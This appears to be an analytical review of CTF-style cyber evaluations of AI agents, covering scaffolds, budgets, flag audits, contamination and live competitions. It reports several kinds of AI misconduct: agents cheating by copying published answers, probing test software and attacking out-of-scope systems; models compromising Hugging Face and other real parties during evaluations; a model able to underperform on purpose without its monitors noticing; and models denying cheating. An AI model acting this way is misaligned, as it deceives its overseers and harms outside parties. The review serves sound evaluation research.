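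The number of attempts doesn't explain the gap either. The August researchers made 1,435 attempts with six models on 240 challenges from four sets, or almost exactly one attempt per model on each challenge. Anthropic averaged over ten attempts and *Beyond Success Rate* over three, but an average estimates the same success rate as a single attempt, only more precisely. Of the whole-challenge scores in the table, only the 82% in *CT0* benefits from taking the best of several attempts.

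That leaves the scaffold and the targets. The agent in *Beyond Success Rate* ran in a single loop with a command line and Python, and condensed its history whenever its memory was nearly full. The August tests used D-CIPHER, in which a planning agent assigns tasks to several executing agents. Passing work between agents uses tokens, so $3 may buy less progress with D-CIPHER than with a single loop. D-CIPHER can do well on other targets, though. With the same models and cap, *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* reports median recovery rates of 79% on InterCode-CTF, 86% on a small set drawn from NYU CTF Bench and 87% on a set from the training company Hack The Box.

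Something about Cybench in particular must have caused trouble. Its harder challenges may have used up the budget, or some of its targets may not have worked. In at least one web challenge, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't connect to the target because the target's network address led nowhere. However, the median model reached the exploitation stage in 70% of its Cybench runs, which suggests that broken targets caused only some of the failures. The failures most likely came from a combination of an expensive scaffold, a tight budget cap and hard challenges, along with some broken targets. Settling the question would require running both agents on the same installation of Cybench.

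Refusals can have a larger effect than any of these. Claude Fable 5 scored 0% in *Beyond Success Rate* because it refused all 117 attempts before making any tool calls. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of its 117 attempts and succeeded in the other 11, scoring 9.4%. After the researchers' account passed an OpenAI verification check, the same model scored 87.2%. The check may not explain the whole increase, since the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna dropped from 79.5% to 72.6% between the same two rounds of testing. GPT-5.5 refused only 7 of its 117 attempts and Opus 4.8 only 5, so refusals probably don't explain the 36%, unless D-CIPHER's prompts led to more refusals.

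### Tools and prompts

Comparing published scores can narrow down why they differ, but an experiment that changes one thing at a time gives better evidence. Evaluators have known since 2024 that the set-up matters. That year, Zhang and colleagues compared four scaffolds on Cybench. Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research also saturated InterCode-CTF that year with what they called plain agents, mostly by changing the set-up.

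In *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks*, Merves, Conaway and colleagues (2026) measured some of these effects separately. They ran ten models from seven companies on all 200 challenges of NYU CTF Bench, using an extended version of D-CIPHER. They also ran a factorial experiment, which tests combinations of settings to work out what each setting contributes.

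The operating system had the largest reported effect. Agents scored 9.5 percentage points higher on Kali Linux, with more than 100 hacking tools already installed, than on Ubuntu, a general-purpose version of Linux. By comparison, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, beat the runner-up, Gemini 3 Pro, by 7 points (59% to 52%). Comparing scores from laboratories that used different operating systems could therefore easily rank two models in the wrong order.

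The other changes helped less or did harm. When the agent already had good tools, its score often fell if another model wrote its opening prompt or if the prompt included tips for the type of challenge. Using different models as planner and executor brought no meaningful benefit, and pairing a stronger model with a weaker one consistently did worse than using a single model in both roles. Merves and colleagues add that their scores partly reflect how well each model worked with the tools and the software connecting it to them. This may be one reason Opus 4.5 scored only 59% on these university-level challenges after scoring 89% in Anthropic's tests on Cybench, which is meant to be harder.

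A tool can also raise a score without making the agent better at hacking. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* cites an experiment in which web search raised an agent's score from 12.59% to 24.07%, but several of the flags came from published solutions.

### Sampling settings

Evaluators also choose how the model selects its words. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Temperature controls how strongly the selection favours the most likely tokens, and at zero the model always takes the most likely one. Top-p limits the selection to the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, so a top-p of 1 excludes no tokens. A third setting caps the length of each response.

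In *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, Shao, Rani and colleagues (2026) varied tools, budgets and agent design on CTFTiny, a set of 50 challenges from NYU CTF Bench. They chose challenges of varying difficulty, based on how many of 12 earlier agent configurations had solved each one. With D-CIPHER's default settings, Claude 4 Sonnet solved 38 challenges and GPT-4.1 solved 20.

Claude solved about 32 to 34 challenges when top-p was between 0.25 and 0.85, and 38 when it was 1. It also did best at the highest temperature. Shao and colleagues conclude that randomness helps strong models explore, but the evidence for this is thin. The defaults were a temperature of 1, a top-p of 1 and responses of up to 4,096 tokens, and Claude's best result in all three comparisons is the same 38 that it scored with these defaults. One lucky run could therefore make all three defaults look best.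 GPT-4.1's score hardly changed with temperature or top-p, and was never higher than 21.

The limit on response length had a clearer effect. When the researchers doubled it to 8,192 tokens, GPT-4.1 solved 10 challenges, half as many as before. They suggest that longer responses become wordy and distract the model. An evaluator could easily make this change expecting it to help.

### Planning and memory

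Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, tested whether scaffold design still matters as models improve. They ran five published agents on XBOW, a set of 104 CTF-style web challenges. The agents completed 27% to 39% of the challenges with GPT-4o and 40% to 49% with GPT-5. Deng and colleagues conclude that better models reduce the advantage of one design over another, because many designs worked around weaknesses, such as a short memory, that newer models largely no longer have.

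In percentage points, though, the gap between the best and worst agents shrank only from 12 to 9, and the team's new agent widened it again. With GPT-5.2, the best of the older agents completed 61% of XBOW, while the new one, PentestGPT v2, completed 85%. The comparison probably overstates the new agent's advantage, since its designers tuned it but ran the others with default settings. Even so, the choice of scaffold clearly still mattered.

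To design the new agent, Deng and colleagues read the logs of 200 failed runs. In 42% of them the agent lacked a tool or some piece of knowledge, or used a tool wrongly. In the other 58% it had what it needed but forgot passwords it had found earlier, committed too soon to one idea, went on exploring without ever attacking, or failed to connect the steps of an attack. They traced these planning failures to agents' inability to judge how hard a line of attack would be, so PentestGPT v2 keeps a running estimate:

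difficulty = 0.3*H* + 0.3(1 − *E*) + 0.2*C* + 0.2(1 − *S*)

All four inputs run from 0 to 1. *H* is the estimated number of steps left, relative to the other lines of attack. *E* is the agent's confidence in the evidence so far, *C* is the share of the model's memory already in use, and *S* is the success rate of earlier attempts along this line. If the difficulty is above 0.6, the agent gathers more information. If it is below 0.3, the agent attacks, and in between the model decides. The agent drops a line of attack if its difficulty stays above 0.8 after three attempts.

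Suppose the agent has found a scrambled password and could try to crack it. The job looks short and the evidence is good, so *H* = 0.2, *E* = 0.8, *C* = 0.1 and *S* = 0.5. The difficulty is 0.06 + 0.06 + 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.24, so the agent starts cracking. After a string of failures, the values might be 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The difficulty is then 0.70, so the agent looks for something else to try. On one test machine, an older agent failed to crack a password 47 times and never tried another approach, while PentestGPT v2 gave up on cracking and found a different way past the login.

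Deng and colleagues then measured what each part of the design contributed. GPT-5.2 with a bare command line completed 54% of XBOW. A library of tools raised this to 68%, the planner to 77% and a separate memory to 85%. On a simulated company network of five machines, the tool library made no difference, but the planner and the memory each let the agent take over one more machine. A scaffold that is good enough for short puzzles may therefore badly understate what the same model can do in a longer attack.

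Letting the model reason at length before it answered usually added another 6 to 10 points on XBOW. According to *Section 3*, Anthropic left this feature off when its model got a perfect score on Cybench, but gave the model a tool for thinking between steps.

### Partial credit

Cybench's subtask questions allow partial credit but also give the agent hints. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) instead gave partial credit by grading the agent's log after the run. Their test, DeepRed, has ten challenges, each a complete virtual machine. The agent works from a second machine running Kali Linux and tries to gain root access, meaning full control of the target. The agent gets 60 steps, and the scaffold prompts it to reflect and plan after every five.

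Grading works as follows.

1. The researchers turn a published solution into a list of checkpoints, such as identifying a service, recovering a password or gaining a first foothold.
2. A language model condenses the log of the run into a step-by-step summary.
3. A second model reads the summary and marks each checkpoint as passed or failed. It goes by what the agent achieved, whatever tools the agent used.
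4. The score is the share of checkpoints passed, averaged over three runs.

To see whether this could replace human graders, four people marked 60 runs, with two of them marking each run. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of marks on which two graders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The human graders averaged 0.78 with each other, and the best pair of models reached 0.72 with the humans. But when Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, kappa was negative whichever model did the marking, which means agreement with the humans was worse than chance. An evaluator who used that model without checking it against human graders would have published meaningless scores.

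GPT-5.1 Codex Max did best of the ten models, passing 35% of checkpoints on average. The runner-up passed 22% and the weakest model 5%. In preliminary tests, no agent captured a root flag on any of the ten machines. If the main runs went the same way, all ten models would have scored zero on a flag count.

The logs also show where agents got stuck. The agents made most of their progress in the first 20 steps. Some got into an ordinary user account and searched for the flag there without trying to gain full control, while others repeated commands that had already failed or redid work because they hadn't saved the results. Al-Kaswan and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to planning and memory, and think most of the models knew the tools well enough. Deng and colleagues' results suggest that a better scaffold could prevent some of these failures. An evaluator who sees such a log has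 reason to expect higher scores soon, which would not be clear from scores of zero alone.

A checkpoint score counts every checkpoint equally, so a score of 35% may consist mostly of the easy early steps. An agent could also lose credit for taking a valid route that the published solution doesn't mention. CTFTiny's designers use a different form of partial credit, the CTF Competency Index, which has a similar problem. It averages a model's marks for six skills, based on a comparison with an expert's solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 24 challenges and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 32, but Pro got the higher index, apparently because it worked more like an expert.

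The 35% is also a poor measure of the best AI of its time, because DeepRed excluded models that cost more than $5 per million input tokens or $10 per million output tokens. GPT-5.1 Codex Max was five months old in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that the same GPT model scored 76% on the company's own CTF challenges.

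### Low scores as evidence of safety

These differences matter most when a developer uses a low score to argue that a model is safe to release. That argument works only if a dangerous model would do well on the test, which requires good elicitation, meaning that the evaluators drew out the best performance the model could give. OpenAI relied on this kind of argument when it treated excellent results on its CTF set and two other cyber tests as necessary for its "High" level. It uses the same reasoning for biology in its GPT-6 Astra system card, where it writes that low performance on a protein-prediction task "may indicate limited Critical capabilities".

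Most faults in a test make a model look safer than it is, because missing tools, a tight budget, an unresponsive target, a poor planner and refusals all lower the score. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 9.4% understated its skill by almost 78 points. A refusal rate helps show what an ordinary user can get the model to do, but not what would happen if somebody got around the refusals.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that agents' performance in simulated network attacks rose with the computing budget and didn't level off. An agent's failure at one budget is therefore weak evidence that it would fail with a larger one.

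Other choices raise the score, such as counting the best of several attempts, allowing web searches that turn up solutions, and guiding the agent with subtasks. Leaving out challenges that won't run can raise or lower it, depending on how hard they are. For a decision about whether to release a model, an overestimate is usually less harmful than an underestimate, because it leads to safeguards that the model may not need. But if a company relies on an overestimate to replace its penetration testers with an agent, real weaknesses could go undiscovered.

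A model might also do badly on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform in evaluations, the model could do so without the company's monitors noticing. This doesn't show that Astra has ever underperformed without being told to. Better tools and larger budgets fix most other causes of a low score, but they wouldn't fix deliberate underperformance.

### OpenAI's thresholds and the Astra decision

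OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets out which capabilities call for stronger safeguards. A model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it can either develop working remote exploits for previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") in well-defended systems or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) restates the Critical level. To reach it, a model must either develop zero-day exploits without help against many hardened systems (those whose owners have added strong protections) or carry out novel attacks on such systems when given only a general goal.

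CTF results have served as a warning, though neither definition mentions a CTF score. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and its GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 76% that November. In December, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach High. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High. It also placed the later GPT-5.6 Sol at High, below Critical.

OpenAI did not use CTFs to make the case for rating Astra Critical, because it had retired its CTF set as saturated. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra and paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It took this precaution before it had shown that the model was dangerous. On September 1, it concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold.

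The evidence came from automated and expert-led tests. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which uses flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. But memory of old flaws may have inflated that score, so OpenAI put together a set of 20 newer ones. Astra scored 39.0% on these and GPT-5.6 Sol 11.5%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, and Astra found and used two zero-days in the process. In the expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

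Irregular, an outside tester, had less success. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets and could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The two sets of tests may have used different targets or given the model different amounts of help. A success generally deserves more weight than a failure here, because a working attack proves that the model can carry it out, while a failure may be due to the test. However, the first route to Critical requires success against "many" hardened systems, a number that OpenAI decides for itself, and its expert tests covered a browser and an operating system.

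## Whether the agent earned the flag: audits of runs and leaked answers

Tight budgets, missing tools and refusals make an agent look weaker than it is. Unearned flags make it look stronger.

Even the toy RSA challenge, whose answer was flag{65}, allows for six ways of getting the flag:

- Exploit: the agent factors the modulus and decrypts the message.
- Derivation: it does the same arithmetic in its written reasoning, without running any commands.
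- Exposure: the organiser left a file with the answer in the folder, and the agent prints it.
- Recall: the numbers are a common teaching example, so the model may remember the answer from its training data.
- Lookup: an agent with internet access finds a course page that works through the calculation.
- Guess: the agent tries a number and gets lucky.

Only the first two show that the agent can do the cryptography. Recall, a form of contamination, can affect only challenges that were public before the model's training ended. Lookup happens during the test, so it can affect any challenge with a solution online, however new.

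### How CTF-Abacus traces a flag

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* introduces CTF-Abacus, a method for working out from an agent's log how it got the flag. The researchers applied it to all 1,435 of their attempts.

1. A program merges the logs of the planning agent and the executing agents into a single sequence of steps. Each step consists of a command and its output.
2. A language model acting as judge labels each step with a stage of a penetration test, based on PTES, and with a technique from a standard catalogue for that type of challenge.
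3. The program finds the first place where the correct flag appears and notes whether it came from the target, an outside source or the agent's own reasoning.
4. The judge identifies the first step that really exploits the target. It has no official solution to compare with, so an agent can get credit for a way in that the challenge's author never planned.
5. The method compares the order of the two events. If the flag came from the target after an exploit, the agent earned it. If the flag came from the target with no exploit before it, the result is an "undemonstrated exploit".
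6. If the flag appeared only in the agent's reasoning, a person decides whether the agent derived, remembered or guessed it.

Suppose the agent in the toy challenge prints a leftover file containing the answer and only then factors the modulus. CTF-Abacus would not count this as a genuine solve because the flag appeared before the exploit.

Step 4 needs the most judgement. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol each judged every run separately, in case either favoured models from its own company. The results below use Claude's labels unless otherwise stated.

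Security researchers then judged 92 of the recoveries again without seeing the verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the "genuine solve" verdicts and 86.7% of the "undemonstrated exploit" verdicts. The second figure probably comes from very few cases. If the sample had the same mix as the full set, it contained about 15 undemonstrated exploits, and the researchers agreed with the verdict on 13 of them. The true error rate for that group could then be anywhere from about 4% to 38%.

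### Where 1,056 flags came from

The agents recovered 1,056 flags. The paper gives most of the counts below, and the rest follow from its totals.

| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Executed an attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| Derived it by reasoning, as confirmed by a person | 115 | 10.9% |
| Saw it in the target's output with no exploit first | 151 | 14.3% |
| Remembered it from training | 9 | 0.9% |
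| Looked it up | 8 | 0.8% |
| Guessed it, found it leaked elsewhere in the run, or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

The last four rows make up the 16.2% of flags for which the researchers found no support. Exposure accounts for 151 of these 171 flags, and recall and lookup together account for 17.

Counting only flags recovered through an executed attack lowers every model's score. The paper gives the drop as 17.4% to 22.6%, but these must be percentage points, because 76% of the 1,388 runs the researchers could evaluate recovered a flag and 55% did so through an executed attack. The difference is about 21 points, or 27% of the flags.

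This stricter score probably understates the agents' skill. An agent that reads a program and correctly works out the flag in its reasoning has shown skill at reverse engineering, even if it never runs anything. If flags derived this way count as earned, the share rises to 83.8%.

The order of the models also changed. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.60, where 1 would mean no change and 0 no relationship. It was 0.88 on Cybench and −0.06 on the Hack The Box challenges. The models were probably close enough together that small corrections reordered them. They lost similar amounts, and the choice of model explained less of the variation between runs than the researchers would expect from chance, so the new order doesn't mean that some models earned their flags much more often than others.

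The choice of benchmark mattered much more. Scores fell by an average of 11.4 points on CTFTiny and 29.8 points on InterCode-CTF. Cybench had the largest share of unsupported flags, at 31.0%, compared with 8.6% on CTFTiny. Cybench scores had less room to fall because the agents recovered few of its flags.

### Exposed flags and broken targets

Exposure is mostly a fault in the challenge. An agent that opens a file and finds the flag in it has not cheated in any ordinary sense, and a penetration tester who found a password that way would report it. Some beginner challenges may also have nothing to exploit, since they are meant to teach people to use a command line. The paper acknowledges that even a human reviewer can't always tell an exploit from a shortcut when the challenge is trivial or its set-up is suspect. This may explain part of the large correction on InterCode-CTF, where general-skills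 tasks are the biggest category.

Deleting the faulty challenges would not solve the problem. Agents recovered at least one flag from 196 of the challenges. Every recovery followed an executed attack in 46.4% of these, none did in 13.3%, and only some did in the other 40.3%. If derived flags are also credited, 33.2% of the challenges still have mixed results. Only five challenges exposed the flag to all six models, so whether a challenge exposes its flag depends partly on where each agent happens to look.

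A broken target can also lead an agent to take a shortcut. When Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't connect to its target in one Cybench web challenge, it went to the organisers' public code repository, which held a write-up with the intended solution and the flag. It didn't carry out any of that solution against the target, but ordinary scoring recorded a success. An agent that reported the target as broken would have scored zero. Evaluators should discard runs with a broken target, whatever the result.

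A simpler check did not work well. It looked for keywords in the command that first produced the flag, and it marked 28.2% of the flags from executed attacks as suspicious, compared with 29.0% of the unsupported ones. A reviewer needs to know what came before that command. Searching a program for readable text, for example, can be sensible analysis or can just turn up an exposed flag.

Genuine solves reached the exploitation stage 89% of the time, compared with 42% for the other solves, though this is partly circular because the judge uses stages like this one to identify genuine solves. Agents with unsupported flags also went straight to reporting a result more often, which is a less circular sign. Reporting steps appeared in 24.8% of their runs and 1.8% of the genuine ones.

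CTF-Abacus has other limits. All the runs used D-CIPHER, and another scaffold might lead agents to take more or fewer shortcuts. The method traces the source of the flag but not the source of the idea for the attack.

### Web search and published solutions

The audit found few lookups, but they may be more common in other settings. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) added a web search tool to D-CIPHER and ran it on 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench. Across GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash combined, solves rose from 68 (12.59%) to 130 (24.07%).

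The logs contained 71 cases of cheating, which Lee and colleagues define as relying on an earlier write-up. In 63 of these the agent copied the flag from an outside source, and in the other eight it used a published solution. One agent found the benchmark's software package online, installed it and printed the flag.

These cases could account for the whole increase. If all 71 led to solves that would not have happened otherwise, removing them leaves 59 solves, or 10.9%, slightly lower than the rate without web search. Some of the 71 may have been repeated attempts at the same challenge, or involved challenges the agent could have solved anyway, so the real rate is probably higher. Still, there is little sign that search made the agents better at hacking.

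The agent's instructions required it to begin with a web search, and the sample plan for binary exploitation suggested looking for "techniques and solutions". Lee and colleagues reply that human players also start by searching. Searching is reasonable in a live competition, where no solution is online yet, but it can bring up the answer when the challenges are old.

### Contamination or harder challenges?

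CTFusion also lets agents compete on new challenges by connecting them to a live competition through a single team account. It passes on only the first correct flag for each challenge, so that running several agents doesn't distort the scoreboard. Each agent still sees only its own progress.

Lee and colleagues tested the three models with two scaffolds, D-CIPHER and EnIGMA, at five competitions in July and August 2025. They allowed three attempts per challenge at up to about $3 each. The average success rate was 6.3% on these live challenges and 14.4% on the old NYU challenges under the same rules. The published percentages imply that there were 176 live challenges. Each combination of model and scaffold solved 9 to 17 of them, and 19 to 35 of the 180 old ones.

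One explanation is contamination. The NYU challenges date from 2017 to 2023, and all three models' training data runs into 2024 or later, so the models may have seen write-ups of these challenges. The other explanation is that the live challenges were harder.

Lee and colleagues compared difficulty using the weights that CTFtime, a website that tracks competitions, gives to each event. The live events averaged 39.64 and the NYU events 31.64. Lee and colleagues regard the two as broadly comparable, but the live events may have been somewhat harder, which would help explain the gap.

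The weights are also a crude measure. They depend on participation, past placings and votes, and each one covers a whole event. All six combinations solved something at UIUCTF, the event with the highest weight, while two apparently solved nothing at CubeCTF, which had one of the lowest. SekaiCTF was clearly too hard, since five of the six apparently scored nothing there. But leaving it out would raise the live success rate only to about 8%, so it doesn't explain the whole gap.

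Of the failed attempts on the NYU challenges, 45% ended because the agent had spent its $3 budget. If a challenge takes slightly more work, an agent that would otherwise have solved it could therefore fail because it runs out of budget.

In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues tried to remove contamination directly by telling D-CIPHER not to use any "pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment" and to rely on its own reasoning. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, this reduced the success rate on the NYU challenges from 13.6% to 9.7%. With the same two models, D-CIPHER scored 5.4% at the live events. Taken at face value, the instruction closed a little under half of the gap between the NYU challenges and the live events.

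This result may be misleading. An instruction in a prompt can't erase what a model has memorized, so some contamination may remain. The instruction may also make the model use less of its general security knowledge, which would lower the score for a reason unrelated to contamination. The drop is also only 14 solves out of 360. If the runs were independent, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

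Contamination and harder challenges probably each explain some of the gap, but the evidence doesn't show how much. Lee and colleagues call their results suggestive. A stronger test would give the same challenges to two versions of a model, one trained before the write-ups appeared and one trained after. Both versions would also attempt a set of new challenges, to measure how much the later one had improved in general.

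The CTF-Abacus results are compatible with a large role for contamination, because CTF-Abacus and the study by Lee and colleagues measure different things. CTF-Abacus found only nine remembered flags among 1,056, and the share of unsupported flags was smallest on CTFTiny, even though its challenges come from the same NYU collection that Lee and colleagues suspect of contamination. But if a model remembers from a write-up which attack works on a challenge and then carries it out, CTF-Abacus would count this as a genuine solve, because the exploit comes before the flag. The model would lose that advantage on a new challenge, and its score would fall.

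The two results are therefore compatible if models seldom output memorized flags but often use memorized methods. Penetration testers also rely on attacks they have seen before, so using a memorized method isn't always a fault. But a solve is misleading when the model has memorized which attack fits that particular challenge, because choosing the attack is often the hard part.

The two studies also differ on lookup because Lee and colleagues gave the agent a search tool and instructions to use it, whereas the CTF-Abacus runs used D-CIPHER's default configuration.

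### How researchers have checked their results

Researchers have only recently begun to check successful runs. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, reviewed 19 papers describing 18 systems that use language models for attacks. Every paper reported success as a yes-or-no result, and only six of the systems had their intermediate steps analyzed. All the papers included a review of errors in the logs, usually done by the papers' own authors. But a review of errors will miss unearned flags, because they count as successes.

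Happe and Cito expect public tests to end up in training data eventually. One common precaution is to use only vulnerabilities that became public after the model's training ended. This excludes older techniques, though, which matter because company networks often run old software. They recommend two other measures:

- Randomise names, passwords and file paths each time the test runs, so that a remembered answer no longer fits.
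- Put a canary, a distinctive piece of text, in the test and its documentation. If a model can reproduce the canary, the test was probably in its training data.

Randomising the flag as well would stop a model from recalling it or copying it from a write-up. The model could still remember or look up the method. To prevent that, evaluators would have to change the vulnerability itself, which amounts to writing a new challenge.

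A different problem is that an agent given several ways in may use only the easy ones. In an earlier project, Happe and colleagues used a practice machine with many weaknesses and found that the models always took the same easy routes. These were real exploits and would have been worth reporting in a penetration test, but the runs didn't test whether the models could have used the harder routes. The researchers later built a separate machine for each type of vulnerability.

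An audit can show that an agent really earned a flag, but the flag may still be weak evidence of skill at penetration testing. Happe and Cito point out that reverse engineering and writing new exploits are mostly work for security researchers, while penetration testers more often look for bad settings and known vulnerabilities. Forensics is usually the job of other specialists, so solving a forensics challenge might not matter to an employer looking for a penetration tester.

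### Attempts to cheat

In July 2026, AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an analysis of its own cyber tests. AISI counted as cheating any action that broke a task's rules or went outside its scope in order to take a shortcut. Every model it checked attempted this in some runs without being prompted to. The Decoder gives the rates as 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less.

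Common attempts included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the testing software for the answer. AISI used a language model to find these attempts and treats the rates as lower bounds because the model may have missed some.

These rates can't be compared with the 16.2% of unsupported flags in CTF-Abacus. AISI counted cheating attempts, successful or not, as a share of all runs. CTF-Abacus reported unsupported flags as a share of recovered flags, and most of the agents with unsupported flags broke no rule. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated them.

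Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable alternative to reading the log. The models didn't consistently admit to cheating when AISI asked, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

Audits are slow because somebody has to read what the agent did. In October 2026, AISI announced Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

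### Internet access as a design choice

Real attackers can use the internet to download tools and read documentation, so an evaluator who denies an agent internet access may underestimate what it can do. But access also lets the agent look for published answers, and it puts people outside the test at risk.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models under internal cyber evaluation compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, an outside company. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports that in the same month, agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber evaluation at AISI.

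AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, while OpenAI had meant to keep its models offline. OpenAI (2026) also reports that a model attacked a real website during CTF-style tests at Irregular, which should have been offline but were connected by mistake. An evaluator can't assume a test is isolated just because it was planned that way, or because the agent was told in its prompt that it has no internet access.

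The OpenAI case shows how an answer key that an agent might be able to reach can invalidate a test. The models were taking the public ExploitGym test, and Fortune reports that they correctly worked out that Hugging Face held the solutions. A model that obtains the solutions this way may demonstrate a serious ability to attack real systems, but its score would be meaningless.

Errors in some of AISI's task prompts also contributed by leading the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. AISI doesn't think these errors fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes did the same thing with correct instructions. AISI had not told the agents to leave outside systems alone when using the internet.

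Evaluators can provide some of the benefits of internet access offline. Kali Linux includes many of the tools an agent would otherwise download. A local copy of software packages and technical documentation would also help, as long as it excludes write-ups of the challenges. The agent still couldn't search for recent information, as a real attacker could.

After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it could tighten controls on internet access, monitor evaluations as they ran, and reconsider how it designed its tests. Evaluators now have to justify giving an agent internet access, and extra checks should confirm that each task can be solved by the intended route. By October 1, 2026, AISI had made these changes and could resume most of its evaluations, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Later that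 month, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

The new controls may also affect scores, because an agent with restricted internet access has fewer ways to cheat but may have fewer legitimate tools. If a model does worse on AISI's tests after October 2026 than a similar model did before, evaluators will need to rerun the older model under the new conditions before concluding that the newer one is less capable.

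## AI agents in live hacking competitions

Live competitions reduce contamination and have agents compete against humans under a time limit. Anthropic entered Claude in seven competitions during 2025 and points out that a few days is enough time to try new prompts but not to improve the model.

Organisers of live competitions have less control than laboratory researchers do. They can't choose who enters, and they seldom know how much entrants helped their agents or spent on them. An AI entry may be a single agent running unattended or a dozen copies supervised by a professional, but either appears as one line on the scoreboard.

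### The first AI entries, 2025

In 2025, Palisade Research opened AI tracks at two competitions and offered a total of $7,500 in bounties for agents that did well. Petrov and Volkov (2025) report in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* that AI teams reached the top 5% of 400 teams at AI vs. Humans and the top 10% of 8,000 at Cyber Apocalypse. They consider this a cheap way to elicit a model's capabilities, since outsiders compete to get the most out of the model and may find methods that a laboratory's own staff would miss.

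A team's percentile depends on which teams are counted. The best AI entry at the first event was CAI, an agent framework from the company Alias Robotics. Its makers, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), report in *Cybersecurity AI* that it finished 21st. That is roughly the top 5% of 400 teams, but only the top 13% of the 163 teams that the makers count. The smaller total probably leaves out teams that never scored.

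Petrov and Volkov also found that agents could reliably solve challenges that took a median participant up to an hour. On Cybench in 2024, unguided agents solved no challenge that took the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. The two limits may not be far apart, because the fastest team can be several times quicker than a median participant.

Anthropic's five jeopardy entries had mixed results.

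| Competition, 2025 | Challenges solved | Claude's place |
|---|---|---|
| picoCTF (high-school students) | 32 of 41 | 297th of 10,460 |
| AI vs. Humans | 19 of 20 | 30th of 161 |
| PlaidCTF (expert) | None | Not ranked |
| DEF CON qualifier (expert) | None | Not ranked |
| Airbnb's contest for technology companies | 15 of 30 | 39th of about 180 |

The rankings partly reflect circumstances unrelated to skill. Claude started AI vs. Humans 32 minutes late because the researcher in charge was moving house, and Anthropic calculates that it would have come 22nd if it had started on time. Several copies of Claude also worked on different challenges at once, so a company that paid for more copies could have finished sooner.

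At the Airbnb event, Claude solved 13 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place, but it solved only two more in the next two days. It seems to have quickly solved the challenges it could and gained little from the remaining time. Its failures at PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier are consistent with this, although about 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF also solved nothing. These results are weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 can do, because those models are much stronger.

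### NeuroGrid

The largest comparison so far took place in November 2025, when Hack The Box ran NeuroGrid, a 72-hour competition in which human-only teams and AI-agent teams competed separately on the same 36 challenges. The challenges covered nine subjects and four levels of difficulty. The figures below come from Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*.

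| | AI-agent teams | Human-only teams |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 156 | 1,337 |
| Attempted at least one challenge | 120 | 958 |
| Solved at least one | 87 (73%) | 441 (46%) |
| Solve rate among teams with at least one solve | 27% | 16% |
| Solve rate on very easy challenges | 42.6% | 19.1% |
| Solve rate on easy challenges | 20.1% | 5.9% |
| Best team | 32 of 36 | 36 of 36 |

Hack The Box's headline figure is that AI teams had 3.2 times the solve rate of human teams. The company divided the AI solve rate by the human solve rate on each challenge, then averaged the ratios. This gives hard challenges a lot of influence. If five AI teams and five human teams solved a hard challenge, its ratio would be 8, because there were eight times as many human teams. An easy challenge that half the AI teams and a quarter of the human teams solved would have a ratio of 2. These ratios average 5, even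 though the AI teams' overall solve rate on the two challenges would be only about twice the human rate.

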